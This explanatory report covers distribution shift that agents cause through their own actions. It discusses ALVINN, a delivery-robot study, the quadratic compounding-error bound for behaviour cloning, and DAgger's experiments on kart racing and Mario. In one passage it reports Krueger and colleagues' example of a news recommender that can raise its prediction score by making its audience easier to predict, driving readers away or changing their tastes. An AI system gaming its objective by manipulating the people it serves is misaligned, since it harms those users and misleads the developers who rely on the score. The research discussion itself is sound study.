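# Distribution shift that agents induce through their own actions

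## How an agent's actions decide what it sees next

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a machine-learning system learned from and the data it encounters in use. The cause is often external, such as the arrival of winter, a hospital's purchase of new scanners or a change in customers' habits. An agent, which is a system that takes a series of actions to carry out a task, can also cause the mismatch itself, because each action affects what situation it faces next. Engineers encountered this problem in the late 1980s with a neural network for driving. It has since occurred in robot arms, game-playing programs and the language-model agents of 2026.

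An ordinary classifier does not influence what it sees next. For example, a program that sorts photographs of moles into harmless and suspicious will receive the same next photograph whatever answer it gives. If it errs on one picture in a hundred, a clinic that shows it a thousand pictures can expect about ten errors, and one error does not make the next more likely. Statisticians call such examples independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., because they all come from one source and none affects another. Most statistical learning methods rely on that assumption, as does the common practice of setting some examples aside before training and using the error on them to predict the error in use.

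### A robot drifts off the pavement

In *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion*, He, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a network to steer a delivery robot by camera, using recordings of people driving such robots by remote control. The recordings came from Coco Robotics machines in several US cities and included 3,040 one-minute runs, or about fifty hours of driving. Most of the footage is uneventful, with the robot moving straight ahead on a clear pavement.

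Suppose the trained robot turns a few degrees too far to the right. The error does no harm at first, but the next camera image shows the edge of the pavement closer than almost any image in the recordings, so the network's next command is more likely to be wrong too. A second wrong turn puts a wheel on the grass. The recordings contain hardly any images from there, because the human drivers corrected their course long before that point. The robot's errors lead it to increasingly unfamiliar views, which lead to worse errors, even though the street hasn't changed.

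He and colleagues measured one pass through this loop. They rebuilt recorded scenes in three dimensions and rendered them from positions slightly off the original path to simulate drift that no driver had produced. When a version of their network trained without examples of recovery predicted the robot's position one second ahead, its error was about two and a half times as large on the drifted views as on ordinary ones. Some of the difference may come from the rendering, since artificial images are themselves unfamiliar to the network. Adding examples of recovery to the training data reduced the error on drifted views by about 30%, but it was still nearly twice the error on ordinary views.

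An agent's actions can also affect its later inputs without changing the outside world. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a self-driving car that takes its previous action as one of its inputs. In human driving, the previous action almost always predicts the current one, since a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago. A network that learns this pattern will keep braking after a single mistaken touch of the brake, because the mistake is now part of its input. The same feedback is possible in any agent that reads a record of its past actions.

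### States, policies and the data they produce

The *state* is everything about the situation that is relevant to the agent's next action. The robot's state includes its position, its speed and the pedestrians nearby, and the camera shows only part of it. A language-model agent's state is the whole history of the task so far and the agent's environment, such as the files on a computer. A *policy*, written π, is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each state, and it is usually a trained network. The *horizon*, T, is the number of steps in a task, so a robot that makes five decisions a second for one minute has a horizon of 300. A *rollout* is one run of a policy from start to finish, and a *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions it produces.

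Most of what follows uses the *state distribution*, d_π, which is how often each state occurs when policy π is acting. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define it as the mean, over all T steps, of the probability of each state at that step, given that π has chosen every earlier action. Two policies on the same pavement have different state distributions. The environment is too complicated to write down, so the only way to learn about d_π is to run π and record the states that occur.

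Two such distributions can be far apart. In a hypothetical example, a human driver has a wheel on the grass in one step out of 1,000, and a learner in one step out of 20. If a one-minute run has 300 steps, the learner gets 15 images from the grass in a single run, as many as the human gets in fifty.

The human driver in this example is the *expert*, meaning the person, planner or stronger model that the learner copies. The simplest way to copy an expert is *behaviour cloning*, which means recording the states the expert met and the actions the expert took, then training a network to predict the action from the state, as one would train the mole classifier. The copy will rarely be exact. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, lists reasons including a network that is too small, too few recordings, noisy sensors and clumsy demonstrations. The learner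 will therefore almost certainly make some first error.

A little notation makes the difficulty exact. Let ℓ(s, π) be the loss in state s, a number that grows as the policy's action departs from the expert's, and let π* be the expert's policy. Behaviour cloning looks for a policy that makes the first of these two averages small, while success in use depends on the second:

- the average of ℓ(s, π) over states s drawn from d_π*
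- the average of ℓ(s, π) over states s drawn from d_π

The average loss over d_π* uses the expert's states, which stay fixed while training adjusts π. The average over d_π depends on the policy through both the loss and the states, so every adjustment to π also changes the situations it has to handle. A policy can do well on the expert's states and badly on its own, and in the worst case its total error grows with the square of the horizon. Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger, which addresses this by asking the expert what to do in states the learner has reached.

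Researchers call data *on-policy* when the policy being trained or tested reached the states the data come from, and *off-policy* when another policy did. The label is relative to a policy, so fifty hours of human driving are on-policy data for the human drivers but off-policy data for a robot trained on that driving.

The images violate both parts of the i.i.d. assumption. They are not independent, because the image at step 41 depends on the steering at step 40. This is also true of the expert's recordings, but developers avoid much of the problem by shuffling the images before training. The images are also not identically distributed, because the training images follow d_π* and the images in use follow d_π. Shuffling doesn't fix this, because it can't add the images of the grass that nobody recorded.

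### Two ways to test an agent

An *open-loop test* gives the agent recorded states and compares its answers with what the expert did. The next recorded state is the same whatever the agent answers, as with the photographs of moles. In a *closed-loop test*, the agent's actions affect the states it sees next. Open-loop tests are cheap, safe and easy to repeat, so developers of self-driving cars have relied on them heavily. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field, object that open-loop scores often fail to measure how well a policy recovers from its own mistakes. *CriticalScenes* (2026), a paper on generating dangerous traffic situations for training, attributes this to the missing feedback, since a planned path can look reasonable beside the recorded one and still turn out differently once the car replans repeatedly in a scene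 that responds to it.

Two networks for delivery robots scored similarly on one open-loop test but performed very differently on real pavements. He and colleagues compared their own network with an older one, CityWalker, which they had retrained on the same recordings. On ordinary recorded views, the errors in position one second ahead differed by about 3% when each network was scored on its single most likely path. Another open-loop score, which credits a network with the best of several candidate paths, separated the two clearly. On real pavements, the new network reached its goal in 90% of trials and the retrained CityWalker in 70%. The new network avoided pedestrians 76% of the time, compared with 29% for CityWalker. On a 400-metre route, a human operator had to take over 4 times for the new network and 11 times for CityWalker. The trials covered only four routes, by day and by night,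 so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

### Three kinds of shift

The distribution of what a robot sees can change in three ways. The world can change by itself, as when snow covers the pavement. The robot can move to different states of an unchanged world, as when it steers onto the grass. The robot can also change the behavior of people around it, as when pedestrians notice that it always stops for them and start to walk straight across its path.

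Steering onto the grass is an example of *self-induced shift*, a form of what statisticians call *covariate shift*, where the inputs differ between training and use but the right answer for each input stays the same. The right way to steer off the grass did not change, but the training data contained very little about it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of failure modes in AI, makes the same distinction, noting that a policy can alter the situations it encounters even when the environment's rules remain fixed. It also cautions that a difference in distribution does not by itself establish a failure, which applies to every case of shift. For example, a robot that handles grass well can drive on it without a problem.

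Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, found "distributional shift" used for several different mismatches. They propose to reserve the term for cases where some component of the interaction has changed, such as the sensors, the rewards or the way the world responds to an action. On their definition, the robot on the grass suffers from poor data coverage, not a shift. Researchers in imitation learning, including Spencer and colleagues, call it covariate shift. The two groups disagree about the term, but both accept that a policy can reach states its training data hardly cover while the world's rules stay the same.

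Two lines of research deal with systems that change the world or the people in it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, coined the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for any shift that an algorithm's own behaviour causes. The definition covers the robot on the grass, but their main example is a news recommender that developers score on how well it predicts clicks. Such a system can raise its score by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict, either by driving some readers away or by changing what the others like. Krueger and colleagues do not think the effect is always bad, since a good collision warning prevents the crashes it predicts. In the same year, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, in *Performative Prediction* (2020), formalised predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank that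 expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, so changing the model can change the data. To the bank, this looks like ordinary drift, and the usual response is to retrain. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, the basic version of the theory has no memory, so the data depend only on the current model and not on earlier ones. It therefore describes whole deployments, whereas the robot's trouble builds up from one step to the next within a single run.

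A language model's answers can change what its users ask for next. In *When Both Sides Adapt*, Li (2026) constructs an example with two models that draft emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests, but one writes excellent drafts far more often, and users who receive an excellent draft come back with a harder request. In the second round, the better writer succeeds 72.2% of the time and the other model 83.3%, even though the better writer is at least as good on both routine and hard requests. A live trial would therefore rank the two models in the opposite order from a test on a fixed list of prompts. The figures are invented, but the effect requires only that users learn what a model can do.

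The rest of this report is mainly about self-induced shift when the rules of the world stay fixed. It is the simplest of the three to state, and it alone can make a good test score misleading. It does not make failure inevitable. The robot that turned too far to the right might have turned back at the next step and ended up only a few centimetres off course. Whether an agent recovers like this depends on the task, the training data and how the policy behaves just outside that data, and the eight cases that follow differ in all of these. A *fixed test set*, a collection of inputs that someone chose before the agent acted, may contain none of the states that would show whether the agent recovers. Each case therefore raises the questions of when small errors grow and what a test would have to contain to show it.

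## ALVINN: a driving network trained only on good driving

ALVINN, short for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network, was a small neural network that steered a van along roads. Dean Pomerleau developed it at Carnegie Mellon University starting in the late 1980s. The van, a modified Chevrolet called Navlab, carried a video camera, a laser range finder and several computers. Pomerleau saw early on that a network that copies a careful driver gets no practice at returning to the middle of the road, and he found a way around the problem. About two decades later, theorists worked out how much harm the problem can do.

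### From simulated roads to a human driver

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) described a first version of the network that learned without any human driving. Its inputs were a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, a coarser grid of range readings, and one unit indicating whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. These 1,217 inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 steering units, one for each curve the van could follow from sharp left to sharp right. For training, a program drew 1,200 artificial road scenes. The right answer for each was the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. After 40 passes through these scenes, the network came within two units of the right answer on about 90% of new artificial images. It then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

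The artificial scenes showed the road from many positions and angles, including some well off centre, and each was paired with the steering curve that led back to the centre. This gave the network examples of recovery from the beginning of training. But the scenes took about six hours of computing time to generate, and they didn't always resemble the real road. When the artificial roads curved less than the test road, the network did badly on sharp bends. Multi-lane or off-road driving would have needed a far more elaborate scene generator.

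Pomerleau therefore turned to real driving. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) describes training "on-the-fly", a live form of behaviour cloning in which a person drives the van while the network learns to predict the person's current steering direction from the current camera image. The network had also become simpler, with 960 inputs from a single sensor, five hidden units, 30 steering units and just under 5,000 connections.

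Pomerleau had already warned in 1988 that examples of accurate driving would not be enough. As with the delivery robot, recordings of good driving don't show how the road looks from its edge or how to steer back. The better the driver, the fewer such examples the recordings contain. The driver could swerve on purpose to provide them, but the network would also learn to swerve unless someone paused training during each swerve and resumed it for the return.

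Live training had another weakness. On a long straight stretch, the network got hundreds of nearly identical images, all with the answer "straight ahead", and lost what it had learned about bends. Pomerleau traced both problems to training data that did not represent the whole task.

### Fourteen views that the camera never took

His remedy was to manufacture the missing views from the ones he had. The procedure ran in a cycle:

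1. The camera takes an image, and the computer reduces it to 30 by 32 pixels.
2. Software makes 14 altered copies, each showing the road as it would look if the van stood somewhere else on it.
3. For each copy, a formula works out how the van should steer from that position.
4. The original and its copies replace 15 of the 200 examples in a training buffer.
5. The network trains once on all 200 examples, and the cycle starts again.

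In the 1990 version, the software gave each copy a random shift of up to 1.25 metres to either side and a random rotation of up to six degrees. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) described a simpler scheme, with seven shifts to each side in steps of 25 centimetres and no rotation. To keep the perspective right, the software moved pixels near the bottom of the image, which show the ground close to the van, further than those near the top.

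The steering for each copy came from a geometric rule. Pomerleau assumed that the driver was heading for a point a fixed distance ahead, and that the right action from any displaced position was to head for the same point. If the driver is going straight and the point is seven metres ahead, as in the 1988 version, a van one metre too far to the right has to turn left along a circle with a radius of 25 metres to reach it. A van 25 centimetres too far to the right needs a much gentler turn, with a radius of about 98 metres. The network thus gets corrections that grow with the displacement, although the driver made none of them.

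If each new batch replaced the oldest examples, a long straight would soon fill all 200 places in the buffer. In the 1990 version, a new example replaced one with a similar steering direction, so images of bends stayed in the buffer on long straights. In the 1991 version, the new batch replaced the ten examples on which the network's error was lowest, plus five chosen at random. The random replacements were included because the driver sometimes steered wrongly for a moment. The network can't fit such examples, so their error stays high, and they would accumulate if only low-error examples were replaced.

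About 50 cycles were enough, so a network learned to follow a road from some 50 camera images and 700 synthetic ones. This took about five minutes, with the driver going four miles an hour. The network could then drive the same stretch, and parts of the road it had not trained on, at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed. Separate networks handled a dirt track, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, for up to half a mile at a time. Neither paper compares these networks with one trained without the shifted images, so it is unknown how much those images contributed to the success. Pomerleau's argument for using them is still convincing. In 2026, He and colleagues applied the same idea when they rendered a delivery robot's surroundings from positions off its recorded path.

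### What the remedy takes for granted

Road following suits this trick unusually well. To compute what the camera would have seen from a metre to the left, Pomerleau needed to know only the camera's position and angle relative to the ground, which he could treat as a flat plane. Trees and parked cars rise above that plane and come out distorted, but the distortion probably mattered little at 30 by 32 pixels.

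The larger assumption is that a formula can replace the expert. Geometry can determine how to steer back to the middle of an empty road, but not how to respond to a cyclist who has just wobbled, and no formula can determine what a good programmer would do after a colleague's bad edit. For such tasks, the training process has to ask an expert, which is the idea behind DAgger.

Pomerleau also had to know beforehand which mistakes the network would make. When a van follows a road at a set speed, its steering affects the view almost entirely through two numbers, how far the van is to one side and how far it points away from the road's direction. An agent that controls more than its steering can make many more kinds of mistakes, and nobody can be sure of having listed them all.

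Even on the road, the synthetic views covered only what Pomerleau varied. He trained one network on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. It drove well in that direction but swerved from one side of the road to the other on the way back. He inspected the hidden units and found that the network had only weak detectors for the road itself and had relied mostly on the ditch, which was on the left during the return trip. Shifting the image sideways moves the ditch and the road together, so no number of shifted copies could have taught the network to distinguish the road from the ditch.

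### Why the cost can grow with the square of the horizon

Pomerleau's papers explain why a cloned driver may fail, but not how badly. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, supplied the missing calculation. Suppose each step of a task has a cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the total cost that policy π can expect over T steps. Let ε be the learner's error rate on the expert's states, meaning the probability that it picks a different action from the expert, averaged over d_π*. Then

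J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The extra factor of T comes from what may happen after an error. Without it, the result would be Tε, the expected number of errors for a learner that errs with probability ε at each of T steps. Sokolov (2018) goes through the proof in *Behavioral Cloning*, a lecture at Heidelberg University. The proof only requires adding up probabilities. In it, ε_t is the learner's error rate at step t when the expert has chosen every earlier action. These T rates average ε, so they sum to Tε. The proof also assumes that the expert always picks the same action in the same state.

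1. Imagine the expert and the learner starting from the same state and having the same luck. As long as the learner has chosen every action as the expert would, the two are in the same state and have paid the same cost.
2. The learner is therefore still among the expert's states when it makes its first mistake, and the probability that this happens at step i is at most ε_i. The probability that it has made some mistake by step t is at most ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_t.
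3. Once it has made a mistake, it could be anywhere. But no step costs more than 1, so at step t it pays at most 1 more than the expert. Its expected extra cost at step t is thus at most ε_1 + … + ε_t.
4. Now add up these extra costs over all T steps. The rate ε_1 appears in every one of the T sums, ε_2 in all but one, and so on, and no rate appears more than T times. The total is at most T × (ε_1 + … + ε_T), which is T × Tε, or T²ε.

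Janson's Harvard lecture *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (2024) derives the same bound more briefly. On average, the learner disagrees with the expert Tε times along the expert's path, and each disagreement can add at most T, the length of the task, to the total loss.

The longer proof shows that early mistakes do the most harm because they can affect more steps. If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum in the last line is T(T + 1)ε/2, about half the bound of T²ε. The sum reaches the full bound only if the learner makes all its errors at the first step.

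### An example that reaches the bound

Ross and Bagnell constructed such a case with three states, s0, s1 and s2, and two actions, a1 and a2. Every run starts in s0. The expert picks a1 there, which leads to s1, and then picks a2 for the rest of the task, which keeps it in s1 without penalty. The learner copies the expert perfectly in s1, but in s0 it picks a2 with probability εT. This leads to s2, where the learner stays until the end and receives a penalty of 1 at every step.

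This learner's average error rate on the expert's states is only ε, because just one in T of those states is s0, where its error rate is εT. But it incurs a cost of T with probability εT, so its expected cost is T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, one run in ten goes wrong at the first step and incurs a cost of 100, for an expected cost of 10. Janson's version uses rewards instead of costs and gives a loss of εT(T − 1), because the first step earns no reward even for the expert.

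The learner also acts wrongly in s2, where the expert would pick a1. This error doesn't affect ε because the expert never visits s2. More recordings of the expert might reduce the learner's mistakes in s0, but they would contain no examples from s2.

The example works only while εT is at most 1, because εT is a probability. Once ε exceeds 1/T, the bound also stops being informative, because it is greater than T, the highest total cost any policy can have.

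### A sequence that copies its own mistakes

Quadratic growth can also occur when the error rate is the same at every step, which may seem less contrived than Ross and Bagnell's example, where all the error is in one step. Kääriäinen had found such a case in 2006, and Ross and colleagues give his formula in a footnote to their paper on DAgger. In his case, a program labels the items of a sequence in order with 0 or 1, and its input at each step includes the previous label. This is the correct label during training but the program's own label in use.

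Sokolov works through the simplest version, in which all the correct labels are the same. "Repeat the previous label" is then a perfect rule, and the program follows it except that it flips the label with probability ε. After a correct label, the program errs with probability ε, but once it has erred, it repeats the mistake until it flips the label again. A self-driving car that keeps braking because it has just braked has the same problem.

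Let p_t be the probability that the label at step t is wrong. Either the previous label was wrong and the program repeated it, or the previous label was right and the program flipped it:

p_t = (1 − ε) p_(t−1) + ε (1 − p_(t−1))

If the sequence starts from a correct label, so that p_0 = 0, the solution is p_t = ½ [1 − (1 − 2ε)^t]. Adding this up from step 1 to step T gives Kääriäinen's formula for the expected number of mistakes:

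T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε) + 1/2

For small ε and moderate T, this is close to T(T + 1)ε/2, the proof's figure for a constant error rate. With ε = 0.001, the program is wrong about 9% of the time by step 100, although it would be wrong 0.1% of the time if tested with correct previous labels. The table compares the expected number of mistakes with the number for a program whose errors do not feed back, and with the number for a variant that, after a wrong label, gets the next one right half the time.

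| Steps (T) | No feedback | Copies its mistakes | Recovers half the time | Bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 17.7 | 0.4 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 2 | 1,000 |

Doubling the length from 100 to 200 steps almost quadruples the copying program's mistakes. The growth eventually slows, because in a very long sequence the program ends up wrong half the time, and its mistakes then increase in proportion to the length T.

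The variant that recovers also has an error rate of 0.001 after a correct label, so the two programs would get the same score on a test that supplies correct previous labels. But the variant makes only twice as many mistakes as there would be without feedback, and the number stays proportional to the length. The programs differ only in what they do after a mistake, which the test doesn't measure.

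### The assumption behind the worst case

T²ε is an upper limit because step 3 of the proof counts every step after the first mistake as a complete loss. This overstates the loss when the learner recovers or the mistake hardly matters. In both examples, recovery is absent or extremely rare. The copying program recovers only through another accidental flip, which takes 1,000 steps on average when ε is 0.001. Ross and colleagues showed that a much smaller bound holds when the expert could quickly repair any single mistake and the learner's error rate is low on the states it reaches itself. In later experiments, cloned policies did far better on many tasks than T²ε suggests.

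ALVINN's results were an early hint of this. The 1988 network was off by more than two units on about 10% of new artificial images. With ε at 0.1, the bound permits total failure from the tenth step onwards, yet the van completed its 400-metre path. The comparison is rough, because the artificial images were not sampled from the states any driver encounters, and an answer three units out may still keep a van on the road. But the network had also trained on views from all over the road, each paired with the way back to the middle, so it had some training in how to recover from a steering error.

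## Super Tux Kart and Super Mario: asking the expert about the learner's own states

Running a half-trained player shows which awkward situations it gets into, and an expert can then supply the right action for each. This is possible even in a video game full of moving enemies, which has no equivalent of Pomerleau's geometric rule for steering back to the middle of the road. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, joined later by Geoffrey Gordon, built three training methods on this idea in 2010 and 2011. They tried the last, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), on a racing game called Super Tux Kart, on Super Mario Bros. and on handwriting.

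### Forward training and SMILe

Forward training, which Ross and Bagnell introduced in 2010, uses a separate policy for every step of the task. The expert's first actions train policy 1. Policy 1 then makes the first move of a new run, the expert takes over, and the expert's actions at step 2 train policy 2. Next, policies 1 and 2 make the first two moves, and so on up to the final step. Each policy therefore trains on the kind of states it will meet in use, including those that earlier policies reached by mistake. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) explains that later policies can copy how the expert recovers from earlier policies' errors, so the errors stop compounding. But a lap in Super Tux Kart takes about 1,000 decisions, so forward training would need 1,000 policies, trained one after another, and there would be no usable driver until the last was ready. The method also can't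 be used for tasks with no fixed length.

SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) avoids this with a mixture of policies that starts as the expert alone and gradually shifts to learned policies. In each round, a new policy trains on the states the current mixture visits, then takes over a fraction α of the expert's remaining share of the decisions. With α = 0.1, the expert's share falls to 90% after one round, 81% after two and about 12% after twenty. After the last round, SMILe removes the expert and divides its share among the learned policies.

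At every step, the finished mixture picks one of its policies at random, and older policies are more likely to be picked. After twenty rounds with α = 0.1, the first policy, which is plain behaviour cloning, still chooses about 11% of the actions, while the newest chooses 1.5%. The mixture therefore keeps making bad moves that its better policies have learned to avoid. The theory behind SMILe also requires very small changes, with α of the order of 1/T² and the number of rounds of the order of T² log T. A lap of 1,000 decisions (T = 1,000) would take millions of rounds.

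### The algorithm

DAgger pools the data instead of the policies. It runs as follows, with π̂ standing for a learned policy:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂_1.
2. In round i, let the expert choose each action with probability β_i and the current learner π̂_i choose it otherwise. This mixture is π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i.
3. Run π_i for one or more runs of T steps and record every state it visits.
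4. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states, including the ones where the learner acted.
5. Add these states and answers to D, and keep everything from earlier rounds.
6. Train the next learner, π̂_(i+1), on the whole of D by ordinary supervised learning.
7. After N rounds, keep whichever learner copies the expert best in validation.

In step 4, the learner steers the kart, and the expert's answers only label the data. If the learner is heading for the edge of the track, the expert may pull the joystick hard to the left, but the kart will still go over the edge. The dataset gains a view of the edge with the answer "hard left". Step 5 keeps the old data so that the next learner can still drive in the middle of the track.

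Developers usually set β_1 = 1, so that the first round is behaviour cloning and they don't need to specify a starting policy. After that, β can shrink by a constant factor each round or drop straight to zero. Expert help is useful early on because a poor learner acting alone may spend whole runs in states that a better one would never visit.

The expert's help has to fade because the recorded states come from the mixture, not from the learner alone. Even a small β matters in a long run. If the expert has a 1% chance of acting at each of 300 steps, it will act at least once in about 95% of runs, and the learner won't have that help when it runs alone. Ross and colleagues prove that the mixture's state distribution differs from the learner's by at most 2Tβ_i, summing the absolute differences in probability over all states. Their guarantee requires the average β over all rounds to approach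 zero.

### Handing over one step later

Suppose DAgger has produced a policy π that disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the states that π itself reaches. This ε is an average over d_π, whereas the ε in the T²ε bound was an average over the expert's states. As before, J is the expected total cost and no step costs more than 1. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

where u, the *recoverability*, is the most that one wrong action can add to the expected cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The proof compares runs in which the learner hands control to the expert one step later each time.

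1. If the expert acts throughout, the expected cost is J(π*). If the learner acts throughout, it is J(π). In between are runs where the learner takes the first t steps and the expert takes the rest.
2. Compare a handover after step t − 1 with a handover after step t. The learner takes all the steps before t in both cases, so the states at step t have the same distribution, which is the learner's own. The expert takes all the steps after t in both cases. Only the action at step t can differ.
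3. If the learner picks the expert's action at step t, the later handover costs nothing extra. If it picks another action, the extra cost is at most u. The expected extra cost is therefore at most uε_t, where ε_t is the probability that learner and expert disagree at step t.
4. Moving the handover from the start of the task to the end takes T such changes. Together they add at most u(ε_1 + … + ε_T), which is uTε.

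For the sequence-labelling program that copies its own mistakes, the cost is the number of wrong labels. An expert who takes over after a wrong label gets the next one right, so u is only 1. The program makes 4.7 mistakes on average over 100 steps, so its error rate ε on the states it reaches itself is 4.7%. The bound is 1 × 100 × 0.047 = 4.7, which equals the actual average. The program errs only 0.1% of the time after correct labels. The 4.7% rate also includes errors caused by feedback, which training on the program's own states can reduce.

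Mistakes do much more damage in other tasks. In *Cliff*, a task that *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) uses in a proof, a learner that falls gets no reward for the rest of the run. An expert who takes over at the bottom can't climb back up. A fall at step t therefore loses all T − t remaining rewards, and u is of order T. As *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) points out, the bound then returns to the order of T²ε, so the loss stays proportional to T only if errors become rarer as the task gets longer. Suppose a learner steps off the cliff with probability 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on. By step 99 its error rate is down to 1%, but its chance of getting past that step without a fall is only 1 in 100.

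DAgger does not change u, which depends on the task and the expert. If the expert driver can get the kart back to the middle of the track within a few steps, u is small no matter how long the race is.

### Why some round must produce a good policy

The bound is useful only if training can find a policy with a small ε on its own states. It isn't obvious that it can, because each retraining changes the policy and therefore the states it visits. A learner might correct a drift to the left, start drifting to the right, and keep alternating indefinitely. Ross and colleagues address this with *online learning*, the study of decisions made in rounds when the losses may change unpredictably between rounds.

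Suppose a commuter picks one of several routes each morning and finds out in the evening how long each would have taken. After N days, the commuter's average *regret* is the average time spent minus the average time on the best single route over the same days. A method of choosing is *no-regret* if average regret shrinks to zero or below as N grows, under any traffic pattern. A no-regret method doesn't guarantee short journeys, because every route may be slow.

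In DAgger, a round takes the place of a day and a policy takes the place of a route. The loss of a policy in round i is its average disagreement with the expert over the states that π̂_i visited. (This leaves out β, which adds a term that fades.) The argument then takes three steps:

1. The loss of π̂_i in its own round is its error rate on its own states, which is the quantity that matters in use.
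2. If the method is no-regret, the average of these losses over N rounds is at most ε_N + γ_N. Here ε_N is the error rate of the best single policy in the learner's class on all the states from all the rounds, and γ_N is a limit on the average regret that shrinks to zero.
3. At least one number in any list is no larger than the average. So at least one of the N learners has an error rate of at most ε_N + γ_N on its own states.

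The good policy may not be the last one, so the algorithm ends by choosing among all the policies. Bagnell writes that the last one is usually good enough in practice.

Retraining on all the data so far is called *Follow-The-Leader*, because it always picks what would have done best up to now. This strategy can fail. For example, if two routes are jammed on alternate days, a commuter who always takes the one with the better record may hit the jam every day. Ross and colleagues therefore assume that the loss is *strongly convex*, meaning roughly that its graph is a bowl with no flat parts. New batches of data then shift the bottom of the bowl less and less, and the average regret falls roughly in proportion to 1/N. The method they used for the kart, which minimises squared error plus a penalty on large weights, meets this condition. Deep networks don't, so the proof does not cover them, although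 Bagnell reports that DAgger often works well outside the proof's conditions.

Together, the two results give J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1) after on the order of uT rounds, ignoring logarithms and assuming unlimited data in every round. With only a few runs per round, the number of rounds rises to the order of u²T². These estimates were very pessimistic, since the kart needed only 15 rounds for a lap of 1,000 decisions.

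### When no policy fits all the data

The strength of the guarantee depends on ε_N. According to Bagnell, either the supervised learning problem becomes too hard to solve, or some round produces a policy that matches the expert with only about Tε error over the whole task. If the learner's policy class contained the expert's policy exactly (realisability), ε_N would be zero. DAgger does not require this, but some policy in the class must do well on all the collected data, including the states that poor early policies reached.

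*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) constructs a case where DAgger settles on the wrong policy. Each run passes three forks, and the learner can represent only two policies, "always left" and "always right". The expert goes left at the first fork and usually left at the other two. But a quarter of attempts to go left at the first fork end up on the right-hand side, and from there the expert chooses to go right at both remaining forks.

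A learner that starts with "always right" receives the answers left, right, right in every run. "Always right" matches two of the three, so retraining keeps it, however many runs DAgger adds. Yet "always left" would disagree with the expert only 0.5 times per run on its own states, compared with once per run for "always right". If DAgger begins from a single demonstration, it gets stuck with "always right" one time in four. With more demonstrations the risk soon becomes tiny, and cloning from enough of them always finds the better policy. DAgger's guarantee still holds in this case, but it is too weak to be useful because even the best policy on the collected data errs on a third of it.

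Laskey and colleagues, however, compared DAgger with cloning in 100 randomly generated grid worlds. DAgger clearly did better when the learner was a linear classifier too simple to represent the expert's policy, but the two did equally well with deep decision trees, which could represent it. DAgger therefore helped more when the learner was limited, even though its guarantee is weakest in that case.

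### The kart, Mario and handwriting

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Star Track, a Super Tux Kart course that floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. When it does, the game puts it back in the middle of the track. A person supplied the correct steering. The learner was a linear formula that turned the colours of a 25-by-19-pixel image into a joystick position five times a second. Training ran for 20 rounds, each of which added one lap, or about 1,000 data points.

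Cloning didn't improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were all much alike and contained few recoveries. Bagnell reports that the cloned driver fell three or four times a lap. After 20 rounds, SMILe still fell about twice a lap, partly because it chose among policies at random. DAgger almost never fell after five rounds, and after 15 it didn't fall at all. It used the same linear formula as the cloned driver, so the cloned driver's problem was its training data rather than the formula. The comparison covers only one track, which is forgiving because a kart that falls is put back in the middle.

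In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future. The learner used 27,152 yes-or-no features, most of them describing what was on the screen, to decide five times a second which of four buttons to press. The stages were randomly generated and fairly easy, with a time limit of 60 seconds and an average length of 4,200 to 4,300. The score was the distance Mario covered. Each round added 5,000 data points.

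The cloned player often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching one, so the recordings had no examples of what to do when an obstacle was directly in front of Mario. More recordings didn't help. Under DAgger, Mario also got stuck in the early rounds, but the training data then included the planner's actions for those positions, and later learners escaped by jumping.

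DAgger scored 2,980 when the expert acted only in the first round and 3,030 when β halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that occasional expert actions freed Mario when he got stuck in early runs, which kept near-copies of one position from filling the data. When β fell by only 10% a round, the score rose much more slowly and was still rising after 20 rounds. Even the best version covered only about 70% of an average stage. The learner's inputs left out some of the information the planner used, so perhaps no policy in its class could have matched the planner closely.

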